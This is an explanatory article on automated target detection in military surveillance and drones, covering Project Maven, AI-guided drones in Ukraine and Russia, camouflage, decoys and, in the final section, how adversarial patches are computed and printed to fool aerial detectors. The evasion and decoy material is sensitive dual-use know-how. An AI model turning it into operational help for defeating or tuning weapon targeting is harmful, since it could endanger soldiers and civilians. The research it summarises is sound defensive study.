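# Security risks of automated target detection in military surveillance and unmanned systems

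## How automated target detection works and where armed forces use it

Automated target detection uses software to find objects of military interest, such as vehicles, aircraft, weapons or people, in sensor data. Armed forces apply it to drone video, satellite images, radar and radio signals. Most of this work belongs to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and interpretation of information about an enemy or an area. Since 2025, the same kind of software has also steered large numbers of small unmanned weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The software's central component is a detector, a trained model that locates objects in the data and assigns each one a class and a confidence score.

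A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a target where there is none (a false positive, or false alarm). Haze, an unusual camera angle or thin training data can cause either error without enemy interference. In war, the enemy gains from both, because a miss protects a missile launcher and a false alarm can waste a missile or send it at the wrong people. Anyone who wants to cause these errors has to interfere with some stage of the process that turns a camera image into a decision.

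### From camera frame to decision

A surveillance drone filming a road might capture a missile launcher driving among ordinary trucks. Each frame is a grid of coloured pixels, stored with the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the lens. People influence what each frame shows by choosing where to fly, where to point the camera and how far to zoom. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground, a ten-metre truck is 40 pixels long, and no later stage can recover finer detail. The drone usually compresses the video, which loses a little more detail, and sends it by radio to a ground station. On a weapon with its own computer, the frame goes straight from the camera to the processor.

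The detector takes in a frame and outputs a list of objects, giving the corners of a box around each one, a class such as "launcher" and a score such as 0.71. Most current detectors are neural networks, which use layers of numerical filters to pick out edges and textures and then larger arrangements of them. The network proposes many overlapping boxes, and a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster. To train the network, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and name them, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches those labels. A detector trained only on trucks, tanks and launchers will either miss a crane or label it as whichever of those it most resembles.

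The score measures how strongly the pixels match a learned pattern. A score of 0.71 means a 71 percent chance of being right only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them. Someone sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software drops every box that scores below it.

The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame by predicting where each object should appear next and looking for a matching box nearby. This produces a track of each object's path and speed, and its coordinates on the ground once the software adds the camera's position and angle. Most trackers discard a box that appears in only one frame, and most continue a track across a short gap, such as when a truck passes under a tree.

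On the ground, an analyst sees the track as a coloured box on the video or a symbol on a map. The analyst can study the raw picture, request data from a second sensor, correct the label or reject the report. On board a weapon, the track goes to the flight controls as a steering correction. If the target lies 30 pixels left of the image centre, the weapon turns left. An operator can call off the attack only while the radio link holds.

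Some weapons add sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors into one judgement about an object. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (2026), describe drones that merge camera, infrared, acoustic and radar data into a probability score for each possible target and lock on once the score passes a preset threshold. Their account is general and gives no test results.

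### Thresholds, recall and precision

Two ratios describe a detector's performance at a given threshold: recall, the share of real targets it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real targets. Lowering the threshold lets weaker matches through. Some of these are launchers in shadow or half under a net, so the detector misses fewer targets, but many more are buses and timber lorries, so false alarms rise. No threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms, because the scores of real launchers overlap with those of trucks that look like launchers.

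A detector that looks good on paper can still produce mostly false reports. In an invented example, a detector surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. Its recall is 90 percent, so it reports 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false-alarm rate, the share of other vehicles that it wrongly reports as launchers, is 5 percent, so it also reports 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 90 of the 585 reports the analyst receives are correct, a precision of about 15 percent.

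Moving the threshold changes the mixture. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two are equally invented:

| Threshold | Launchers reported | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

The best row depends on how the detections will be used. An analyst who has time to recheck detections may accept the low setting because it misses almost no targets. Even the high setting would be alarming on a weapon that acts on its own output.

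The precision is low because launchers are rare. On a test set in which half of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same detector would return 4,500 correct reports and 250 false ones, a precision of about 95 percent. A precision figure from a trial therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the targets were, and in a real search they are usually scarce.

Checking several frames reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the errors in each frame were independent. Suppose the tracker accepts a launcher only if the detector reports it in at least three frames out of five. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would drop from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the 495 false alarms to around a dozen. But a timber lorry that resembles a launcher in one frame still resembles one in the next, so the tracker removes brief errors and leaves most of the false alarms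 caused by objects that look like launchers.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance in a single score, mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 percent. A predicted box usually counts as correct if the area where it overlaps the true box, divided by the total area the two cover together, reaches a set minimum, commonly 0.5. Researchers then lower the confidence threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is the mAP. This score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to performance on a particular mission. An average precision of 90 percent for trucks and 40 percent for launchers gives a mAP of 65 percent, which hides the poor detection of launchers, the weakness that matters most in this case. The score also covers performance across all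 thresholds, while a fielded system runs at only one.

### Cueing, decision support and onboard detection

Armed forces use detector output in three ways, which differ mainly in how much a person can still check. In cueing, the software only directs an analyst's attention to part of a frame. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of the analyst's time, but a miss is harder to notice because an analyst who relies on cues may never look at areas the software has not marked.

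A decision-support system informs or ranks targeting choices but does not itself release a weapon. It combines detections with intercepted messages, maps and reports from other units, and staff use the combined picture to decide what to strike. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) treats this data fusion as a separate product from the vision modules that detect, classify and track, and notes that military AI in Ukraine still mainly keeps a human in the loop. Manufacturers can overstate what their equipment does. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised an AI-assisted workstation for its Orion drone in 2021, but Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judged from recovered wreckage and combat record that Orion is an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft with limited automated help.

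The last use is detection on board an unmanned weapon. It is attractive mainly because it resists jamming, since a drone that can find or follow its target by camera needs no radio signal in the last stretch of flight. In the simplest arrangement, an operator flies the drone to the area, sees the target and draws a box around it, and the onboard computer then follows whatever is in the box. The computer does not need to recognise a tank to do this. Software that searches a scene for tanks and picks one must recognise them, and it has every problem of the launcher example. Advertising obscures this difference. Wilson and Donnelly point out that Russia's KUB munition, sold as having AI recognition, appears to work more like a satellite-guided munition with basic contrast-locking, which holds on to a patch that stands out from its background.

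### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, the best-known military detection programme, is a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to surveillance data. It began with cueing and grew into decision support. The Pentagon deployed Maven's computer-vision models in the wars in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, that the models reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia the same month. The Pentagon and several contractors had trained them on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, including thousands of hours filmed over Somalia. Operators ran the trained models on incoming video to pick out people and vehicles.

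Google, the original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting. The data-analysis company Palantir took over and supplied what became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds in a single display. The number of strikes the algorithms assisted in those first years remains classified, according to Shabibi, whose article examines civilian harm in the Somali campaign.

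Use of Project Maven later grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people were using the system by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The official linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A March 2026 memo ordered that the system become a program of record, a permanent item in Pentagon planning and budgets.

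The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the software to all its commands in October. On 27 November, Poland signed for five years of access for about $300 million, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

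The same AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Epic Fury, or about 340 a day. That figure counts targets struck in a campaign where the system played some part. Judging the detectors would require knowing how many of those targets a detector found first and how many reports turned out to be wrong, which it doesn't show. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and is short of secure computing power, which Harper describes as one of its main worries. Detectors are usually retrained when the battlefield stops looking like the training images, so the shortage may slow fixes to existing detectors as well as new projects.

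### Onboard recognition in Ukraine and Russia

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator to identify the target and generally needed some communication with that operator. Much of this remains true in late 2026, but it is becoming less true each month.

Ukrainian forces commonly use automated target detection for terminal guidance, in which a weapon locks onto a target and completes the strike without further human intervention. Short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a video headset, received it on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed in 2026, and from that spring they hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, according to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. Interceptor drones also use it. Varenikova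 (2026), in The New York Times, counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November.

Its effectiveness is harder to establish. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quoted an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and performed badly on vehicles driving over uneven ground. An industry figure in the same article thought that Russia's simpler countermeasure to jamming, a fibre-optic cable trailing behind the drone, had done much better. Axe, writing after the 2026 expansion, considers the jamming problem largely solved. These judgements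 probably describe different products at different dates, and none includes a recall or precision figure.

Data for training better detectors is plentiful. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of drone footage from the war in Ukraine.

Russia has gone further towards letting software choose targets. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers found no components for operator control in the ones they examined, but enough computing power to run recognition software. On 6 July, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists believe no operator was controlling it, according to Meduza's summary of a New York Times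 investigation (*NYT*, 2026). The roughly six drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals, and investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. An operator had apparently programmed the route to the station, and the drone was then supposed to pick out a propane tank by itself.

The drone never reached a target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to steer around a nearby building. The civilian deaths appear to have resulted from a navigation failure in the final approach rather than a mistaken identification. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and from wreckage of similar drones that reporters photographed. The newspaper's article does not show the remains of the drone that killed the civilians.

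Autonomy of this kind is still experimental. According to Meduza, both armies have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and Russia has run its tests in Zaporizhzhia since May. The hardware is spreading, however. Ukrainian intelligence reported the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile in August, and the drones that Russia sent against Kyiv on 2 December relied on autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The term "autonomous guidance" also covers some old techniques. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk missiles already navigated in the 1980s by matching camera images to stored pictures of the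 ground. A drone may be able to navigate by camera without being able to recognise an object such as a propane tank, or the reverse.

### Where an attacker can get in

Each stage of the process offers an opening, and the openings differ in how close an attacker has to come.

| Way in | What the attacker changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object or its surroundings, with nets, decoys or printed patterns | An accurate picture that the detector misreads |
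| The signal | What reaches the sensor or travels over the radio link | Missing frames, false echoes or wrong coordinates |
| The training data | Images or labels, before training | A finished model with a planted fault |
| The model | The stored weights, by copying or altering them | Attacks rehearsed on an exact copy, or a corrupted detector |
| The human check | The number and quality of reports, and the time available for each | A person who approves false reports or skips true ones |

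Changing the scene is the easiest way to attack a detector because it requires no access to any computer. An evasion attack changes an object or signal to cause an error while the detector is in use. One form is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a detector fail. Attackers can also interfere with the signal, for example by jamming it or by spoofing, which means sending false satellite-navigation or radar signals.

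Tampering with training data, known as data poisoning, requires earlier and deeper access to a system, but armies that retrain detectors on footage from the front are using images of scenes that the enemy partly controls. Developers appear to take the danger seriously. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, a Russian system for retraining drone detectors near the front, accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft. Bondar attributes this restriction to both performance and security.

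An enemy can recover the model from a drone that fails to explode, although a model on a guarded server may be the hardest thing for an attacker to access. Ukrainian officials said that the Nvidia computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, so specialists could view the stored terrain images and read in the code which kinds of object the drone was supposed to attack. A defender can use that information to decide what to hide and what to imitate.

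An enemy can undermine the human check without any contact with the analyst, by adding false reports to the workload. In the launcher example, an analyst who spends one minute on each of the 585 reports needs almost ten hours to review them all. If the enemy sets out enough convincing decoys to double the number of reports, anyone reviewing them is much less likely to look properly at the 90 real ones, even though the enemy has hidden no launchers.

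## Unfamiliar conditions, disguise and decoys

Detectors make many mistakes even without enemy interference, and cheap disguises work by making those mistakes more frequent. The usual cause of these mistakes is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

### Why detectors fail in new places

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that the algorithm learns for itself during training how colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. If most trucks in the training images stand on pale sand, a dark outline on a pale background becomes strong evidence of a truck. That evidence is missing when the same truck is on a forest road. The object can also change, for example when an explosion removes a tank's turret, and fog, low sun or water on the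 lens can change the image.

A detector usually gives no warning when a scene is unfamiliar. It scores whatever it receives against the classes it was trained on, so an unfamiliar scene can produce a low score for a real tank or a high score for a rock. Engineers may have checked the scores against real outcomes, but that check holds only for conditions like those they tested.

Snow, for example, changes the object, the background and the light together. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed cars in northern Sweden from a drone flying at 120 to 250 metres, with snow cover ranging from none to 15 centimetres. They note that snow hides many of the features a detector relies on, and that most existing detectors were trained on pictures taken in normal weather or on artificial snow. Each pixel covered 11 to 22 centimetres of ground, so a 4.5-metre car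 was only 20 to 40 pixels long even without snow on it. Even people find such cars hard to see from the air in poor light.

How much accuracy a detector loses in bad weather also depends on the model. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), a test of a rescue drone, added digital falling snow to pictures of people. A simple network's accuracy fell from 73 to 58 percent, while a deeper one's fell only from 94 to 90 percent. These results are weak evidence of how well either model would detect a snow-covered launcher from 200 metres, because the drone could detect a person from no higher than 27 metres and the digital snow did not bury anything.

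### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven has the best public record of distribution shift in military use, but that record is a scattering of percentages, rarely defined. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the first algorithm, a week into its combat trials, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to a review by Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Both figures could be right, because "accuracy" could mean recall, and a system with high recall can still produce mostly false detections. In the launcher example, recall was 90 percent and precision was 15 percent.

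*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in 2017 and, a year later in Afghanistan, mistook trees and rocks for people and buildings. The models improved to success rates of about 70 percent in Afghanistan, but the rate dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that it was sometimes even lower there, because the objects were different and the background was largely green.

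The algorithms failed again in Ukraine in February 2022, when it mattered much more. They could not recognise objects in the snow. They also failed to recognise tanks, or to tell intact ones from those with their turrets blown off, so American staff could not use them to judge which targets a strike had already destroyed. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Maven team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models.

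Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the contractors retrained the algorithms overnight, and in The Wire China that the scores recovered but "that took time". Probably a single training run took a night and a useful detector needed many runs. By May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it passed 267, according to Kraus. The team was also lucky in its data, because a stationary column offers far more examples of the right vehicles in the right weather than an army that spreads its vehicles out and hides them. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, the team kept about two dozen for Ukraine.

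The most quoted comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice before it sent a message to a rocket launcher. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data relied heavily on desert imagery, and Maven's success rate dropped elsewhere.

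These figures are now old, and they were always hard to interpret because the summary gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the time each side had. Manson later told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it lacked a baseline for people. Speed can also matter more than a 24-point gap. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

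Public evidence from after 2024 is mostly qualitative. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by the summer of 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones the US was developing.

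According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making about ten false detections per square kilometre long after American staff began using it for Ukraine. At that rate, a district ten kilometres by ten would produce about 1,000 false reports, which is a lot to check. Precision cannot be calculated from this rate without the number of real targets in the same area.

### Tyres on bombers and paint on warships

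An enemy can deliberately cause distribution shift by disguising equipment with materials found in a motor pool. If a disguise lowers the detector's score for a launcher from 0.71 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the software leaves the launcher off its list of detections. The disguise can do this without making the launcher look like something else. The person applying it doesn't need to know anything about the model, unlike a researcher who computes a pattern to defeat a particular detector.

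In late August 2023, satellite images showed odd coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, which sharper images revealed to be tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on the fuselage and, on some, along the wings.

The purpose of the tyres is inferred, mainly from timing, as Ukraine had just modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile flies by satellite navigation to a set location and then uses an infrared camera to search for a match with a stored picture. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match, and a layer of tyres would break up the aircraft's heat outline. Matching against a stored picture is an older technique than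 using a trained detector, but a changed outline can defeat either one. Some observers thought instead that the tyres were crude armour against drones.

The first explanation gained support in September 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes a plane hard for many computer vision models to identify. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated the remark as confirmation of Russia's motive. The remark is better evidence of how the models perform than of why Russia used the tyres, and Moore gave no detection rates with and without them.

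The bombers' survival would not show whether the tyres protect them, because the land-attack Neptune had a claimed range of about 250 miles at the time and could not have reached Engels-2 from Ukraine without changes. The tyres' drawbacks are clearer. Ground crews have to take them off before each flight and put them back afterwards, and they would feed any fire that a small drone started.

Russia's Black Sea Fleet had repainted warships earlier in 2023, around the time Ukraine started using Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that also compares images from its infrared camera with stored ones. Crews blacked out large parts of each ship, reportedly with paint made to suppress infrared. The War Zone said the paint was very likely meant to break up the ship's silhouette and prevent the missile from making a positive match. It cited no test or strike record showing whether the paint worked.

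### Striped trucks in 2026

Russia's next visible disguise was patterned paint on trucks, aimed at drones. Photographs of the trucks began to circulate at the end of May 2026, as Ukraine's "middle strike" campaign against supply convoys grew. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. It resembles the dazzle camouflage that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's range and course harder to judge through a periscope.

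A Russian military blogger gave an unofficial explanation of the stripes, captioning one photograph "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) reported that another Russian channel, Military Informant, doubted that the stripes would affect the algorithms in current attack drones and said the effect would become clear only in practice.

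Outside specialists tended to take the paint more seriously. De Cubber expected it to affect a detector whose training images contained no such patterns. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said it pushed the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resembled the software's training images. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a page from his Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes the problem to models that recognise an object by a few very specific features.

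Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the idea that zebra stripes protect Russian vehicles from drones: "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reported the remark but gave no strike rates for plain and painted trucks, and a commander in his position has good reason to discourage the enemy from painting more of them.

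The disagreement is partly about which stage of an attack the paint is meant to disrupt. A person who has seen a striped truck will recognise it at once, and the paint should matter little to software that only tracks a target the operator has boxed. The paint could matter earlier, while software is searching for targets. According to RFE/RL, the operator of an American-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine has used since the spring, can choose an object that the AI may already have flagged and then leave the drone to attack it. One operator could supervise several drones this way. If the software never flags a striped truck, an operator watching several video feeds may overlook it.

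Newdick also expects the paint to work best in the search phase, and only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, because people notice striped trucks far more easily than green ones. Infrared cameras may not pick up the pattern at all. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Neither army appears to have published a fair test, which would film the same trucks plain and striped, from the same heights and in the same light, and compare the detector's recall.

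Even if the stripes work, they may not work for long. Humphreys told RFE/RL that engineers would need to retrain the detector on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and make more retraining necessary. The swirling design may already be such a change. Moore had made the same complaint about tyres, saying that a new model gains very little if it takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. The overnight retraining in 2022 suggests that the process can be much faster when images are plentiful, but somebody still has to find and label enough trucks in the new paint.

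The stripes may also help Ukraine. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to detect them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle that has them is presumably hostile. A striped truck would then be easier to find than a plain one until its crew repainted it.

A detector that accepted a wider range of appearances would be harder to fool with paint but more dangerous to civilians. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses. Ukraine uses drones to hunt trucks on roads that civilian vehicles share. Lowering the confidence threshold to catch disguised trucks would also increase the danger to civilians.

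### Decoys and the cost of checking them

A decoy imitates the features a detector uses to identify a target. At Engels-2, Russia painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac close to a real one covered in tyres, so that a missile guided by matching images from above might hit an outline instead of the bomber. At a Russian naval base, a painted submarine appeared with a mock sail, the tower that rises from the hull. The War Zone reported both and judged that they were meant to lure weapons away from real targets, but it recorded no case in which either had done so.

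Ukraine has used decoys more than Russia has, and there is better evidence that its decoys worked. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had apparently seen the copies on video and passed on their positions. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav forces set out mock tanks, guns and bridges, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them from high altitude. These decoys mainly deceived people. An automated detector working from the same video has the same visual information, and it can report every copy in view within seconds.

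Better sensors make deception harder. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that nobody could simply put up an inflatable F-35 and expect an enemy with advanced algorithms to believe it. A convincing decoy now has to imitate the heat or radio emissions of the real thing and the routine of people and vehicles around it. But an unconvincing decoy can still help the side that built it, because the enemy has to spend time finding out that it is fake.

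If the enemy in the launcher example adds 200 decoys to the 10,000 vehicles and the detector flags 80 percent of them, the 160 extra false reports raise the total from 585 to 745. If a proper check of each report, with a second image or another sensor, takes five minutes instead of one, the decoys increase the review time from about 49 hours to 62. The figures for the high threshold assume that the detector still flags 60 percent of the decoys.

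| Threshold | Decoys set out | Launchers reported | Ordinary false alarms | Decoys reported | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0 | 90 | 495 | 0 | 15% | 49 hours |
| Middle | 200 | 90 | 495 | 160 | 12% | 62 hours |
| High | 0 | 70 | 99 | 0 | 41% | 14 hours |
| High | 200 | 70 | 99 | 120 | 24% | 24 hours |

If the analysts have only the original 49 hours and take reports in random order, they will check 585 of the 745 reports and reach about 71 of the 90 launchers. The other 19 will be on the list, correctly labelled but unchecked. The analysts could instead cut each check to just under four minutes, but this would make it easier for a good decoy to pass.

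Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from timber lorries, most of which score lower than launchers. It works badly against decoys, which are designed to resemble launchers. In the bottom row of the table, ordinary false alarms have dropped by four-fifths, but decoys outnumber real launchers 120 to 70.

Decoys also use up ammunition. Suppose a hurried analyst at the middle threshold rejects all the ordinary vehicles but cannot tell decoys from launchers. That leaves 250 apparent launchers, of which 160 are fake, so a force that fired one missile at each would waste 64 percent of its missiles. The loss is worst when the missile costs far more than the decoy, such as a cruise missile fired at a wooden truck.

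The effect on trust is harder to measure, but Maven's first months in Somalia illustrate it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms judged each video frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The algorithms were also "picking up everything". The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the tool. Kraus adds that the operators disconnected it. They returned to it after a Maven contractor worked alongside them and, crucially, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. An enemy who uses decoys to trigger constant detections might lead users to switch the detector off again, and they would then lose the detections that people miss.

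Users can also approve reports too readily when they receive too many. One officer described to Manson agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, reported that adding large language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was declining. Checking 5,000 targets for five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts.

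## Printed and painted patterns designed to defeat image detectors

Crews have painted stripes on Russian trucks, but nobody has shown that they first tested the stripes against a Ukrainian detector. Researchers, by contrast, use a detector to compute a pattern that will fool it. This pattern, called an adversarial patch, is usually a sheet of abstract colours. Pasted into a digital photograph, it can ruin a detector's output. When patches were printed on paper and filmed from the air, some worked almost as well and others did not work at all.

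Printed patterns matter more in war than direct changes to an image's pixels. An enemy who could change the pixels would already be inside the network that carries the images. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that an intruder there could do far more destructive things.

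### How a program finds the pattern

A program computes a patch by changing the picture while keeping the detector's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights. It starts with a rectangle of random colours, pastes it onto the vehicles in hundreds of aerial photographs and runs the detector on each one. Because a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, the program can calculate whether making each pixel in the rectangle slightly redder or darker would raise or lower the detector's score. It shifts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats the process thousands of times.

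Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, expressed the goal of the search in one formula, which they adapted from earlier work on hiding people from surveillance cameras:

*L*(*P*) = max *S*(*P*) + *δ* · *N*(*P*) + *γ* · *V*(*P*)

*P* is the pattern, and the program searches for the *P* that makes *L* as small as possible. *S*(*P*) is the set of scores that the detector produces for a photograph containing the pattern. Each score here is the detector's confidence that a box contains any kind of object. The formula takes the highest score because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal a vehicle.

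The other two terms keep the pattern usable outside a computer. *N*(*P*) measures how unprintable the pattern is by adding up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. *V*(*P*) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur away, and small for broad areas of colour. The weights *δ* and *γ* set how much concealment the attacker gives up for a pattern that can be printed and seen by a distant camera.

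A pattern computed from a single photograph would work only in that photograph. The program therefore uses many images and randomly varies the pattern's size, angle and brightness, so the result is a compromise. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much less effective this makes a pattern against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a new pattern for each image, without printing limits, the model lost 47 percent of the vehicle pixels that the pattern did not cover. When they used one pattern for every vehicle and height, the model lost 6.5 percent. Pictures of large failures are therefore hard to judge unless the researchers say how many scenes the pattern was meant to work in.

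Most of these experiments are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the exact model. An enemy will usually know less, and a patch computed for one detector may have little effect on another. Du and colleagues note that patches made for the second version of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, worked poorly against the third.

### From the screen to the car roof

The first aerial work tested patches only in digital images, without printing them. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) laid computed patterns over large military equipment, such as aircraft, in overhead images. They found that a patch could hide the whole object from a detector while covering only a small part of it. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the effect weakened as the viewing distance grew.

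Du and colleagues printed their patterns and tested them against a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained to find cars from above, with a mAP of 50 percent. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They computed the patterns for each site from photographs taken there at the same height. They used two layouts, a poster on the car's roof and a set of three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows the average drop in the detector's score, and includes unoptimised random patterns.

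| Layout and place | Computed pattern, on screen | Random pattern, on screen | Computed pattern, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Strips, side street | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

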